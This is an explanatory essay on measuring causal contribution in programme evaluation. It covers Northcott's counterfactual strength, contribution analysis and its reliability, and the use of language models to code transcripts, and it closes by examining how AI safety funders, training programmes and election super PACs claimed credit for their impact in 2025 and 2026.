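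Rothman and Greenland also describe a kind of fowl that develops yellow shanks, or lower legs, only if it has certain genes and eats yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains will attribute the trait to genes. A farmer who has a single strain and feeds yellow corn to some birds and white corn to others will attribute it to diet. Rothman and Greenland see no reasonable way to divide the causation between genes and diet.

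Whether causes add or interact depends on the unit of measurement. In the cancer figures, drinking triples the rate whether or not people smoke, and smoking quadruples it whether or not they drink, so the two causes do not interact when their effects are measured as ratios. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition and gives shares that total 100 per cent, with 56 per cent for smoking (log 4 / log 12) and 44 per cent for drinking (log 3 / log 12). But these are shares of the logarithm of a rate, and a health ministry is concerned with the number of patients. An evaluator should therefore choose the unit that matters to decision makers before testing for interaction.

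### Strength as a difference from a stated alternative

Many people conclude from examples like these that nobody can say how much any one of several interacting causes mattered. The philosopher Robert Northcott (2008), in *Weighted Explanations in History*, disagrees. Historians argue about whether Rome fell more because of barbarian invasions or internal decay, and Northcott wants to make clear what such a claim means. The strength of a cause C is

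strength = E(C₁ and W) − E(C₀ and W)

Here C₁ is the cause as it actually was, C₀ is a stated alternative, and W is the background conditions, which must be the same in both terms. E is the size of the effect, or its probability if the effect is an event that either happens or doesn't. For example, the strength of a kick is the ball's acceleration with the kick minus its acceleration without it.

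This is the same subtraction as White's Y₁ − Y₀, but Northcott stresses that the alternative need not be the absence of the cause. When a coach brings on a substitute, the effect depends on which player goes off. How strong a cause the sanctions on Iraq were depends on whether the alternative was milder sanctions, no sanctions or military action. In the land example, if a smaller legal charity would have taken A's place and secured 70 titles with B's help, A's strength as a cause falls from 90 to 30.

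The choice of alternative depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Northcott argues that once the alternative, the cause, the effect and the background are chosen, the strength of the cause is as objective as a compass bearing, which also depends on where one stands. Two evaluators who report strengths of 90 and 30 for the same charity may therefore agree about every fact but have chosen different alternatives.

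Northcott argues that we can say how responsible each cause was even when causes interact. Some might deny this for the Nazi government, on the grounds that mass unemployment, Hitler's charisma and widespread anti-Semitism made it likely only in combination. Northcott supposes that the probability of a Nazi government was 0.8 with all three factors, 0.1 without unemployment, 0.2 without Hitler's charisma and 0.3 without anti-Semitism. Subtracting each of the last three figures from 0.8 gives the factors strengths of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. These total 1.8, although the probability they explain is only 0.8. Northcott thinks this is simply what interaction means, and that each factor was responsible for most of the effect.

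One objection is that the answer depends on the order in which the historian removes the causes. With unemployment in place, removing anti-Semitism lowers the probability of the outcome by 0.5. With unemployment already removed, it lowers the probability only from 0.1 to 0.05, the figure Northcott gives for any one factor by itself. Northcott accepts both results because they measure the same cause against different backgrounds. This is a good answer to the question of how much the outcome depended on anti-Semitism, but it doesn't divide the outcome into shares, because the strengths of the causes can total 1.8 or 0.15 when the amount to be divided is 0.8.

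The size of a contributor's effort does not by itself determine its share either. Northcott assumes that neither the British nor the Prussians could have beaten Napoleon alone at Waterloo, so each army has a causal strength of 1 for the victory, even if the British had ten times as many men. The British were the stronger cause of French deaths, because the number killed depends on how many soldiers were fighting. Dividing credit by funding is therefore reasonable for bed nets, where twice the money buys roughly twice the nets, but not for a dam that needed every donor.

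Northcott adds that the effect must also be compared with a stated alternative. A government might have 30 possible policies, five of them radical. Investors' threats to withdraw their money rule out the five, and a minister picks one of the other 25. The threats explain why the policy is not radical, and the minister's choice explains why it is this moderate policy rather than another. Northcott thinks that neither cause is more important until somebody specifies what they want explained, whereas Marxists have often held that the deep structural cause must be the more important one. Advocates are often in the minister's position. An election may explain why there is a climate law at all, while a small group's advocacy explains why the law covers shipping.

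The definition is hardest to use for events that happen once. The strength of a campaign is then a difference between two probabilities, and a probability depends on which other cases one treats as similar. Northcott notes that the same man may have a low chance of cancer as a thin person with healthy habits and a high one as a male with cancer in the family. If 20 per cent of bills on a subject pass, but 60 per cent of those with a minister's backing do, the evaluator has to decide which group a particular bill belongs to. Northcott concedes that the strength can't be evaluated if the counterfactual can't be, but insists that a quantity can exist even when it is hard to estimate. This may not reassure a funder, but the evaluator at least knows which figure to look for.

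### Ranking the causes of a single case

A funder who cannot get percentages might accept a ranking of causes instead. Several scholars have proposed ways to rank the causes of a single event without estimating probabilities, and *Partial Explanations in Social Science* (Northcott, 2012) reviews some of them. Political scientists often explain a single event with a formula like Mackie's. For example, one theory of early modern democracy holds that a country needed a strong bourgeoisie and an aristocracy that was either weak or allied with the bourgeoisie.

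Under Northcott's definition, the strong bourgeoisie gets 100 per cent of the credit because democracy could not have arisen without it. Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees measure a cause, roughly, by the proportion of possible routes to the outcome that include it. The bourgeoisie is on both routes and the alliance on only one, so the bourgeoisie ranks higher. Gary Goertz measures a cause by how often it led to the outcome in similar cases. If the breakdown of the state is necessary for a social revolution but led to one in only 3 of 16 cases, its strength is 3/16, or about 0.19. Northcott's definition would give the breakdown full credit for a revolution that could not have happened without it.

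The scores differ because they measure different things. *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute* (Baron, Beebee and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a forest fire that starts when lightning hits a tree. If the causes are ranked by how necessary they were, oxygen comes first, because there could have been no fire without it, whereas a careless smoker might have started one without the lightning. The lightning comes first if they are ranked by how close each came to being enough, since it made a fire very likely, while forests always contain oxygen and seldom burn.

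Baron and colleagues conclude that causation does not come in degrees. They distinguish the amount of an outcome that someone caused from the degree to which they caused it. If two people each release ten litres of toxic liquid into a lake, and nearly all of one person's evaporates, the other caused more of the pollution. Similarly, the charity in the northern villages caused 60 of the 100 titles, but that doesn't make it more of a cause of any one family's title. A law either passes or does not, so like a single title it has no quantity to divide among the campaigners.

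The philosophers use their own paper to show what a ranking leaves out. They imagine that one author had the guiding idea but did little work, another spent the most hours on tasks that anyone could have done, and a third wrote most of the words. They would respond to the question of who contributed more by asking "contributed more what?"

They also doubt that anyone can combine such measures into one overall ranking. They cite the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting, which shows that no method of merging several rankings into one can meet a short list of reasonable conditions in every case. Suppose a lobbying firm, a think tank and a trade union campaign for a law. On access to ministers, the firm ranks first, the think tank second and the union third. On research, the order is think tank, union, firm. On public support, it is union, firm, think tank. The firm beats the think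 tank on two of the three measures, the think tank beats the union on two, and the union beats the firm on two, so no group beats both of the others.

The argument from Arrow's theorem is weaker for a funder than for a philosopher, because the theorem applies to rankings that don't show how large the gaps are. A funder who scores each group in points, and decides that access is worth twice as much as research, can rank the groups overall without contradiction. Another funder with different weights may get a different order, without either being mistaken about what the groups did.

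### What "importance" can mean

Mayne reached a similar view through evaluation practice. Mayne doubted that the question of which cause mattered most has a quantitative answer, and advised evaluators to word the question carefully, choose which factors to compare, and decide what they mean by "importance". The table takes the four plausible meanings of the word that Mayne offers and applies them to an invented version of the fish farm, in which a ministry dug the ponds, a charity trained the families and a trader opened a shop selling young fish and feed.

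| Meaning of importance | What an evaluator might find | Most important factor |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived influence | Families mention the trader, whom they see every week | Feed shop |
| Role played | Families started farming fish after the course, and the ponds and feed kept them going | Training |
| Money spent | Digging cost eight times as much as everything else | Ponds |
| Constraint removed | Most families already knew how to keep fish and had some water, but could not buy feed | Feed shop |

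An evaluator who writes only that the ponds were the most important factor leaves readers to guess which of the four meanings applies. These meanings are not equally useful. Money is the easiest to measure but, as at Waterloo, it is a poor guide to what the result depended on. Perceived influence depends on what people happened to notice. The constraint removed is the closest to Northcott's strength, because supplying the one thing everybody lacks makes a large difference when the rest is already in place. It is also the most useful for someone planning a similar project elsewhere, who would need to check whether families there lack feed or water.

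Mayne's doubt about a quantitative answer does not apply to every case. When the charities worked in separate villages, the answer was 60 per cent. The doubt is much better founded where evaluators usually turn to contribution analysis, with several causes that need each other and no comparison group. Even there, Mayne's reasons do not show whether the quantity does not exist or just cannot be found. There is no such quantity for shares of an interaction, but Northcott makes a good case that there is one for the difference a programme made.

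Contribution analysts do make comparisons in words. Ton and colleagues give as a model the finding that CDC is the most important financial contributor to a change in a certain country, followed by the reason. The word "financial" specifies the kind of contribution being compared. They also describe cases where programmes are too interconnected to disentangle. If one British programme improves a country's investment climate while CDC encourages fund managers to use the new opportunities, it may be wiser to consider the two together. An evaluator could then report one figure for the pair and explain what each contributed, which is more honest than splitting the figure.

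### Finding out whether the causes interact

Much of the disagreement arises because people are answering different questions. Each question has a sound answer in the case of the charities whose lawyers and land office contacts depended on each other.

| Question | Answer for charity A | Who asks it |
|---|---|---|
| How many titles would the district have lost without A? | 90 | White and Northcott |
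| Was A a needed part of what happened, and how? | Yes, its lawyers prepared the applications | Mayne |
| In what respect did A matter more than B? | It depends on the measure, such as cost or hours worked | Mayne, and Baron and colleagues |
| How many titles can A report if the two reports must total 100? | 50, or any other split the charities accept | Donors who add up results |

If the charities had worked in separate villages, the answer to both the first and last questions would have been 60. An evaluator estimating the size of a contribution should therefore first find out whether the causes' effects add up or interact.

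The best evidence comes from comparing places with neither charity, with only A, with only B, and with both. A factorial trial would create those four groups, but they sometimes arise without one. If A's lawyers had worked in some districts for years before B arrived, and the land office approved 10 applications a year before B's arrival and 90 a year after, the two probably interact. The evaluator would need to check that nothing else changed at the land office that year, and that B had not chosen districts where officials were already becoming more helpful.

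Without such districts, the evaluator can look at how each result came about. If the files show that nearly every successful application passed through both charities, interaction is likely, but the office might have approved some of them without B's persuasion. To help check this, the evaluator can look at how the office treated applications that B never mentioned. The contribution scores in Ethiopia could not show whether there was interaction, because managers did not say whether the supported organisations would have had the same influence alone.

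When two groups campaign together for a single national law, the evaluator sees only what happened when both took part and has to estimate what would have happened with either group alone or with neither. The report should give two estimates for each group, one of what it could have achieved alone and one of what would have been lost without it. Suppose the coalition won £100 million for rural clinics. If one group's estimates are £55 million and £65 million, a funder can reasonably credit it with about 60 per cent. Estimates of £5 million and £95 million are too far apart to support a share, so the evaluator should report the £100 million once, for the coalition, and list what each member supplied.

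## Whether contribution findings can be trusted

An evaluator who gives up on dividing the credit for a coalition's win can still report that each member contributed to it. A funder learns something from that finding only if the evaluator would not have said the same of a member that did nothing, and if another evaluator would have agreed. Both conditions are in doubt for contribution analysis, which has no comparison group and relies heavily on judgement. Dybdal and colleagues think the problem of establishing causes separates evaluation from auditing and monitoring, so a method that could not solve it would add little to a set of audited accounts.

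### Whether the method does without a counterfactual

In 2011 Mayne wrote that contribution analysis "does not involve a counterfactual-based argument". But a year later, in *Making causal claims*, he described a programme as a necessary part of a package, which is a counterfactual claim.

The two statements are compatible only if they refer to different comparisons. A trial compares what happens with the programme to what happens without it, when everyone else is free to react to its absence. The package test removes only the programme and keeps everything else the same. For the fish farm, that means imagining the same pond and feed but an untrained family. Contribution analysis needs the second comparison but not the first.

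In *Causal Claims in Contribution Analysis*, Palenberg traces how Mayne changed his mind about whether the method could, and should, also answer counterfactual questions. Mayne at first preferred counterfactual designs, but by 2011 he argued that they fail in complex settings. In his 2019 work with Ton on estimating the size of a contribution, he moved partway back toward his earlier view.

Palenberg concludes that contribution analysis can flexibly combine elements from several accounts of causation, so two evaluators can write "the programme contributed" and mean different things. One may mean that the result would not have happened without the programme, and the other that the programme played a part in producing it. Palenberg reads the method as mainly generative, but Mayne, its founder, wrote in his last paper that he had "always found discussions on mechanisms confusing" and preferred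 to think in causal packages. The World Bank gives uncertainty about which kinds of contribution claim the method supports as one reason for its 2026 guidance.

### When another group would have stepped in

The difference between the two meanings is clearest when a backup exists. Suppose a group campaigning for women's land rights briefs the chair of the agriculture committee, whom nobody else has lobbied, and she proposes its amendment. A second group had arranged to meet her the following week to ask for the same amendment, but cancelled after hearing about the first group's briefing. The evaluator finds a sensible theory of change, the briefing notes, and an aide who remembers the chair making up her mind during the briefing.

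TASO's *Contribution analysis briefing* quotes Befani and Mayne's proposed rule for such evidence. Under this rule, an evaluator who has verified the theory of change and accounted for the other major influencing factors can reasonably conclude that the intervention was a contributory cause. The first group meets this standard, yet it made almost no difference, because the amendment would have come a week later without its briefing.

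Contribution analysts are right to count the group as a contributor, even though the amendment would have happened without its briefing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* begins from David Lewis's idea that a cause makes a difference "from what would have happened without it". By that test alone, the briefing did not cause the amendment, though most people would say that it did. Philosophers call this *pre-emption*. Lewis dealt with such cases by looking for a chain in which each step depends on the one before. The chair's change of mind on Tuesday depended on the briefing, and once the second group had cancelled, the amendment depended on her change of mind, so the chain is complete. Contribution analysts follow the same kind of chain, so they correctly identify the briefing as a cause and leave out the backup group.

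They leave it out even when they apply the rule perfectly, because the rule covers only factors that influenced the result, and the second group influenced nothing. The table compares this case with two others.

| Situation before the briefing | Did the briefing help to produce the amendment? | Would there have been one without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else was working on the issue | Yes | No |
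| A second group was due to ask the following week | Yes | Yes, a week later |
| The chair had already decided to propose it | No | Yes |

The bottom row is the dangerous one because the group played no real part, yet its own files would show a plan, a briefing and then an amendment, as they would in the other two situations. An evaluator can tell the three situations apart only with evidence from outside the group, such as the chair's earlier drafts or the second group's diary. The bounds that Dawid and colleagues calculated for causal chains suggest that confirming more of the group's own steps would not help much.

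An evaluator could close the gap by adding a step to the six that asks who else was ready to do the same work, how soon and how well. Backups are probably common in policy work, because coalitions divide targets among their members, and another member could often have briefed the chair instead. The evaluator would then report both that the briefing led to the amendment and that a second group would probably have obtained it a week later. The second finding matters more to a funder deciding whether to pay for the next briefing.

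### What reviewers have found in practice

A sound method can still produce poor findings if evaluators skip the hard parts. Nielsen and Lemire searched ten evaluation journals from 2001 to 2023 for articles with "contribution analysis" in the title, abstract or keywords. They found 202, of which 33 explicitly applied or discussed the method. Eighteen of those 33 appeared in a single journal, *Evaluation*. Nielsen and Lemire also report a suggestion by the evaluator James McDavid that some work is contribution analysis only in name.

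Patton warns that a finding of no contribution is extremely unlikely. The best way to test this would be to count the studies that seriously tested a rival explanation, but Nielsen and Lemire don't report that number, or how many studies found no contribution. Their short summaries of the main publications include three applied studies that used a tool designed for rival explanations. Three is a minimum, since evaluators can test rivals without the tool.

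The summaries of the applied studies are mostly favourable, and about a dozen of the studies found the method useful, suitable or relevant, for subjects as different as business support and urban planning. But Vaessen and Raimondo, who applied it to UNESCO's prizes, concluded in 2012 that it had not matured into a rigorous method for impact evaluation. Sridharan and Nakaima, who used it on a homelessness programme in 2023, thought it needed to deal better with programmes that work through several kinds of causal pathway. The favourable verdicts come from the people who chose the method, so they are weak evidence that its conclusions were correct, though they are good evidence that it helps evaluators organise their work.

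Budhwani and McDavid's *Contribution Analysis* (2017), an earlier critical review, described methodological challenges in applying the method and suggested ways to make it more rigorous. According to Nielsen and Lemire, one area it identified for strengthening was causal claims, which the method exists to make. Nearly a decade later, the World Bank's evaluators found that their own use of the method was inconsistent, even though they have more money and training than most evaluators.

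Journals also show only part of the practice. Nielsen and Lemire acknowledge that they left out specialist journals and agency-commissioned reports, where a good deal of contribution analysis appears. Commissioned reports get less outside scrutiny than journal articles, so the published studies may well make the practice look better than it is. Buetti and colleagues published a separate scoping review of the use of contribution analysis in health in 2024.

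Nielsen and Lemire respond by proposing quality standards, which they adapt from those for realist evaluation, a related method. They set these out under eight headings, from the purpose of the evaluation to the reporting. Several would make a weak study easier to spot. Evaluators should

- identify the most important influencing factors and alternative explanations;
- give reasons for the causal links they chose to test;
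- collect both qualitative and quantitative data, from more than one source;
- test the main links and the alternatives systematically and openly.

Nielsen and Lemire call the list tentative and want leading practitioners to develop it. An evaluator could meet every standard without anyone else checking the conclusion. The list doesn't cover who paid for the evaluation, whether another analyst reached the same finding, or how the method performs on cases where the answer is already known.

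### Checking findings against a known answer

Economists know that statistical adjustment can mislead because researchers compared its results with those of randomised experiments on the same programme, as they did for American job training. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for contribution analysis or process tracing. Nor does anyone seem to have published a case in which two teams analysed one programme separately and compared their conclusions. None of the works that Nielsen and Lemire summarise makes either comparison.

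Drawing on research in Uganda, Befani (2016) wrote in *Clearing the fog* that process tracing with Bayesian updating lets evaluators assess their confidence in a contribution claim in a "transparent and replicable way". Anybody can replicate the arithmetic, but evaluators who choose different probabilities can reach very different findings, as in the Ghana example.

A check against experiments would be simple to design. Suppose researchers pick 40 programmes that have had a trial, 20 that worked and 20 that had no effect, and ask contribution analysts to judge each one without seeing the trial's findings. The table gives two invented results.

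| | Reported a contribution: programmes that worked | Reported a contribution: programmes with no effect | Chance that a programme worked, if analysts reported a contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts who rarely say no | 19 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 19 ÷ 37 ≈ 0.51 |
| Analysts who discriminate well | 18 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 18 ÷ 22 ≈ 0.82 |

The chance that a programme worked is 0.5 before anyone reports, so the first group of analysts tells a funder almost nothing in its reports, although it recognises 19 of the 20 successes. This illustrates Patton's worry, but nobody knows which row real evaluators are closer to. The researchers would have to avoid programmes with a ready substitute, because a trial of such a programme could show no effect even though the programme was a contributory cause.

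When nearly every verdict is favourable, high agreement between two teams is not evidence that either can recognise a failure. Suppose both teams study the same 20 campaigns and each reports a contribution in 18, but they name different campaigns as the two failures. They agree on 16 of the 20, or 80 per cent. Two teams that gave verdicts at random, each finding a contribution nine times in ten, would agree 82 per cent of the time on average (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

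Shared criteria might bring evaluators' judgments closer together. *Quality of Evidence Rubrics* (2023) sets out eight criteria for rating the evidence behind a causal claim about a single case, and is meant for methods such as contribution analysis. Two evaluators who used them would have less room to disagree about the strength of the same interview. The criteria would not help if the evaluators had interviewed different people or considered different rival explanations. Patton wrote in 2012 that contribution analysis depends on critical thinking, and warned against putting adherence to a method ahead of it. He was probably right, but findings that depend on the quality of an evaluator's thinking will vary between evaluators, and a funder usually has findings from only one.

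A full second evaluation would double the cost. A cheaper check is to give another analyst the first team's interview notes and documents, without its conclusions, and ask for a separate finding. This would not catch errors in the original interviews, but it would show whether the finding depends on who analyzes the evidence.

### Pay, memory and hindsight

Some errors would bias both teams in the same direction, because evaluators hope to work again for the agency that pays them, and the agency hopes to hear that its programme mattered.

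Contribution analysis is now spreading to people with an even more direct interest in the answer. The World Bank's 2023 scorecard introduced "Results Narratives", which aim to use the method to describe how the Bank's support helps countries achieve lasting development outcomes. Writers given this task start by assuming that the support helped. An agency can reduce the pressure to reach a favorable conclusion by having a separate office choose the evaluator and committing in advance to publish whatever the evaluator finds.

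Evaluators usually rely on interviews to learn why something happened, but the best-informed people often have something to gain. Giving their opinions less weight, as Mayne did in *Revisiting Contribution Analysis*, does not remove the problem, because the choice of interviewees can distort the evidence even when everyone is sincere. Suppose a campaign dealt with 50 officials, 12 of whom think it influenced the decision. If the campaign's staff suggest ten of its friends, the evaluator may hear ten people agree that it mattered. Ten officials chosen at random would typically include two or three who thought so. An evaluator can avoid this distortion by choosing interviewees from the ministry's records of who worked on the decision.

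A third source of error is a theory of change written to fit the results. Nielsen and Lemire's standards, like the World Bank's guidance, call for evaluators to refine the theory as they go, which can hide a failed prediction. If the original theory was that radio broadcasts would persuade farmers, and the final report describes how word of mouth persuaded them, a reader should be able to see that the broadcasts didn't work. Mayne's 12 criteria for a good theory of change do not prevent this, because an evaluator can meet all of them after learning what happened. Evaluators can prevent it by filing a dated copy of the first theory before collecting data.

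Evaluators have found some partial safeguards. In 2012 Delahais and Toulemonde proposed tables that list every piece of evidence on a link, with its source, its strength, and whether it confirms or refutes the link. A reader who sees 30 confirming entries and no refuting ones can ask whether anyone looked for refuting evidence. In a later study of whether research had contributed to sustainable forestry, they also proposed asking experts to review the contribution story.

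### The Relevant Explanation Finder

Evaluators need to examine other causes of the result just as carefully. Lemire's *Contribution Analysis* (2010) found that the method identified important outside factors well but gave evaluators too little help to work out how much influence each had.

Two years later Lemire, Nielsen and Dybdal proposed a remedy called the *Relevant Explanation Finder*, a table with a row for each possible cause. The evaluator classifies each cause as a rival to the programme's explanation or as a factor that worked alongside the programme, and notes the trace it should have left. The evaluator then rates its influence, considering, for example, how closely the evidence matches the cause and how well earlier research supports it. The simplified version below uses invented findings for the agricultural research project, where 16 institutes had begun to use their new plans.

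| Possible cause | Relation to the workshops | Trace it should have left | What the evaluator found | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New planning law | Rival | Plans copy the law's template | 2 of 16 plans do | Low |
| Pressure from donors | Rival | Institutes without donors keep their old ways | All 4 without donors changed too | Low |
| New directors | Worked alongside | Change begins soon after a director arrives | 9 new directors sent staff to the workshops | High, in combination |

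The evidence in the fourth column could have counted against the workshops. If 15 of the 16 plans had copied the law's template, the evaluator would have had to conclude that the law explained most of the change. Because of the second column, the evaluator does not count the new directors' influence against the workshops.

Evaluators who have used the tool generally like it. Biggs and colleagues applied it to a health programme in primary schools and found that it helped them focus, though they wanted simpler criteria. Buregeya and colleagues used it on a health impact assessment and thought it appropriate for complex programmes, and Junge and colleagues used it to study change in the textile industry. Nielsen and Lemire, two of the tool's three inventors, reported these findings. The studies again show that people can use the tool, but they don't show that it leads them to the right answer.

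The table's main limitation is that it includes only the influences somebody has thought of. If a donor quietly told the institutes what to write and nobody has heard about it, the table will omit that influence. The evaluator can reduce this risk by asking the programme's critics and competitors to add rows before the ratings begin. The ratings are still a matter of judgement, but critics can dispute a particular "low" rating instead of the whole account.

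### Tests of language models

Much of the work in these methods is reading transcripts and marking every claim that one thing led to another. Language models can now do a good part of it. Causal Map (2026), which makes software for this kind of analysis, compared a model's coding of 163 interview statements with human experts' coding. The model found about as many valid causal links as the experts did, and in some transcripts it found links they had missed. Its detailed labels differed from theirs, but Causal Map notes that two human coders rarely produce the same labels either. The model's and the experts' maps of the most frequently mentioned factors and links looked very similar.

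The company has an interest in the result, but independent work on a related task found something similar. In *Are LLMs Reliable Coders of Communication Content in Economic Experiments?*, Baranski, Cooper and Lee (2026) tested language models on messages from three published experiments, which research assistants had sorted by hand. They found that the models' coding met the two standards of reliability they had set.

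Both tests concern what people wrote or said. Even if a model accurately records that eight officials credited the campaign, that does not show the campaign deserved the credit. If the campaign chose the eight, better coding will still reproduce the bias. Neither test covers the later steps, where an evaluator weighs rival explanations and decides whether a claim stands.

Language models could still make the missing checks practical. An evaluator could have a model analyse the same files 20 times, with half the runs instructed to build the best case for a rival explanation. If the runs reached opposite conclusions, the evidence would not have settled the matter. Agreement would be less informative, because runs of the same model tend to miss the same things. Researchers could also use models for the comparison with 40 trials, since reading 40 sets of interviews no longer takes years. They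 would need trials with unpublished results, because a model may have been trained on the published ones.

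## How AI safety funders and groups judge their impact now

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or loss of control. If AI turns out well, researchers, companies, legislators and funders will all have contributed, so, as in foreign aid, it will be hard to judge how much each one did. The field's funders and groups judge themselves mainly by growth, by where their alumni work and, since the American elections of November 2026, by how many of the candidates they backed won.

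### A funder that arrived early

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the field's largest philanthropic funder. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts the funder's commitments to AI safety research, security and training at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion likely in 2026. Coefficient Giving calls such figures "a proxy" for the many opportunities it is excited about, so they measure its enthusiasm rather than the results of its grants.

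In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Coefficient Giving says that from 2015 it "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security" by supporting people who went on to do important work. It points out that this was seven years before ChatGPT, when very few philanthropists took the risks seriously. It also describes the growth of ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), a programme that trains AI safety researchers. MATS was some students' side project when it received its first grant of $250,000 in 2019. Its first cohort had five fellows, and it now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 each.

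The remark about other philanthropists is a counterfactual argument. It is a good one for 2015, when nobody else was likely to fund the work, but weaker for the years after ChatGPT made AI famous. If other funders would have backed the same researchers from 2023, the early grants gave the field a head start of about eight years, and their value depends on how much of today's research needed that head start. Coefficient Giving does not estimate this. It also chose its examples knowing how they had turned out, as advocates do in outcome harvesting. An evaluator would want the full list of early grants, including the unsuccessful ones.

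When choosing its next grant, Coefficient Giving reasons much as Howard White would. It tries to equalise *marginal returns*, which means moving money until an extra dollar does about as much good in any of its funds. But it adds that many of its best grants did not fit this pattern, because its staff first had to find a founder or in effect create the organisation. It also tries to back exceptional people and give them freedom, which is close to Teles and Schmitt's advice to judge the advocate. So it chooses new grants using the counterfactual and its opinion of people, but judges past grants using a contribution story. It does not test that story against a rival explanation in either of its two accounts.

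### Counting where the alumni went

Coefficient Giving, citing MATS, reports that over 80 per cent of MATS alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security. This measure follows the view that groups should answer for the effects close to their own work, since a training programme can show what its trainees did next but not that the world is safer.

Alumni surveys can overstate how many people stay in a field, because those who left are probably less likely to respond. When MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes in 2024, 72 people answered, or 46 per cent, which implies about 157 alumni. If, for example, 80 per cent of those who answered (58 people) had worked in AI safety, the share among all alumni could be anywhere from 37 per cent, if none of the others had, to 91 per cent, if all of them had.

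MATS also published an unwelcome result. Three alumni of those programmes reported working on AI capabilities (making AI more powerful), which some people in the field think increases the danger. A programme that counts only the alumni who do safety research would miss this.

Even a complete survey would not remove selection bias. MATS admits 4 to 7 per cent of its applicants, and people who can get in and want to work in AI safety might well have done so without the programme. Because MATS turns away many strong applicants, it could estimate its effect by comparing scholars who only just got in with applicants who only just missed. Suppose that two years later 75 of 100 such scholars work in AI safety, compared with 50 of 100 such applicants. The programme's effect on people near the cut-off would be about 25 points, a third of the headline figure. With groups this small, chance could move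 the estimate by 13 points either way, so MATS would need to pool several cohorts.

A job that goes to a MATS scholar might otherwise have gone to someone else. This matters less than it did for the young people in Coventry, since Coefficient Giving reports that there are more promising projects than people to work on them.

### Early money and claims about policy

Manifund, which lets chosen individuals make grants with other people's money, comes closest to quantifying its share of the credit. In late 2023 its grantmakers gave $335,000 to Apollo Research, a new group that tests whether AI systems scheme against their users. Manifund finds this grant less exciting than some others because it followed $2 million from other funders, which is a judgement about additionality. But it also estimates a return of roughly ten times, based on the approximately $20 million it thinks Apollo raised in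 2026.

Dividing that $20 million by the $2.3 million of early grants gives nearly nine, so the estimate may be a kind of attribution share. That method gives every early funder the same return per dollar, including one whose money Apollo did not need. The amount investors put into a company also reflects the profit they hope for, which is a poor measure of reduced risk.

Funders of AI policy work have made more careful, or vaguer, claims. Longview Philanthropy writes that its policy grantees "worked to shape frontier AI governance" in the United States and Europe, for example by training people for government and arranging talks between Americans and Chinese on AI and arms control. A grantee could do all of this without changing any rules. Coefficient Giving makes a stronger claim about housing, that its grantees "led the charge" on SB 79, a California law. An evaluator could trace that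 outcome through drafts and interviews, but in its letter, Coefficient Giving does not similarly credit grantees with an AI law.

Brad Carson, who heads the pro-safety campaign group Public First Action, said in July 2026 that he had seen more bills and more discussion of AI legislation. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) links the increase to alarm about powerful new models such as Mythos. That alarm is the obvious alternative to the group's campaigning as an explanation, since legislators might have written the same bills after reading the news.

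### The 2026 midterms

In that November's congressional elections, AI money went mainly through *super PACs*, which may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they act independently of the candidates. They spent $79 million across 68 seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The Public First network, which has significant backing from the AI company Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Leading the Future, whose donors include the president of OpenAI, wants light national rules that override state laws.

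Democrats won by a very wide margin. The next morning, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the pro-safety groups had "won big". He also thought that AI had not decided people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. If both are true, something else decided most of the races, so the groups' records of wins need a closer look.

| Group | Record | What lies behind it |
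|---|---|---|
| Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network | 86 wins in 93 races, by its own count | 74 of 74 where its candidate was the favourite, 10 of 18 in competitive races |
| Leading the Future, primaries to June | 25 wins in 26 decided races | Its rival did almost as well |
| Public First, primaries to June | 10 wins in 11 races | Its rival did slightly better |
| Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, which attack candidates friendly to the AI industry | All 11 targets lost | Ten were Republicans in a Democratic landslide |

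A group can raise its win rate by backing candidates who are going to win anyway. Molly White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) finds that the Fairshake network won 56 per cent of its competitive races, and that including safe races raised the figure to 91 per cent. When Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat in 2024, Fairshake announced that this was "thanks to our efforts". The industry then spent $64 million to stop him returning in 2026, and he won. If money had decided the 2024 race, that spending should have made his return harder than it evidently was.

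The two AI networks want different laws, yet both had nearly perfect records in the primaries. One would therefore expect a strong record from any well-funded group that picks its races carefully.

The national swing to the Democrats is the main rival explanation for November's results. *The AI factions* (Gage 2026) lists Public First's results by party. The four Democrats it names won, and four of the five Republicans lost. The same network backed both, so party explains the pattern far better than money does. Gage also warns, about the record of 11 out of 11, that "the money and the wave are hard to separate". The Republican senator Jon Husted is on both groups' lists of targets, so the 11 victories involve only ten people, which is the kind of double counting that the two investors' reports would produce.

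Those ten defeats are only weak evidence that the groups' advertising worked. Suppose that in such a year each target had a 0.80 chance of losing without the advertising and 0.85 with it. The chance that all ten lose is then 0.11 if the advertising did nothing and 0.20 if it worked. By Bayes' rule, an evaluator who initially gave a 0.5 probability that it worked would raise that to about 0.65. To learn more, the evaluator could check whether Republicans lost more ground in the targeted districts than in similar ones where the groups spent nothing.

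Polls do not settle how much AI mattered in the 2026 midterms. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports a *New York Times*/Siena poll in which less than 0.5 per cent of voters named AI or data centres as their most important issue. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56 per cent called them a crucial or major factor. People in the first poll named one issue unprompted, while those in the second rated an issue that the pollster had named, which nearly always produces a larger number. Neither poll shows how many people voted differently because of AI. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, argues that anger over data centres helped the Democrats. The best evidence for that anger is that voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, where they voted on the issue directly. But this is evidence of voters' opinions, and a campaign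 group would still have to show that it had changed them.

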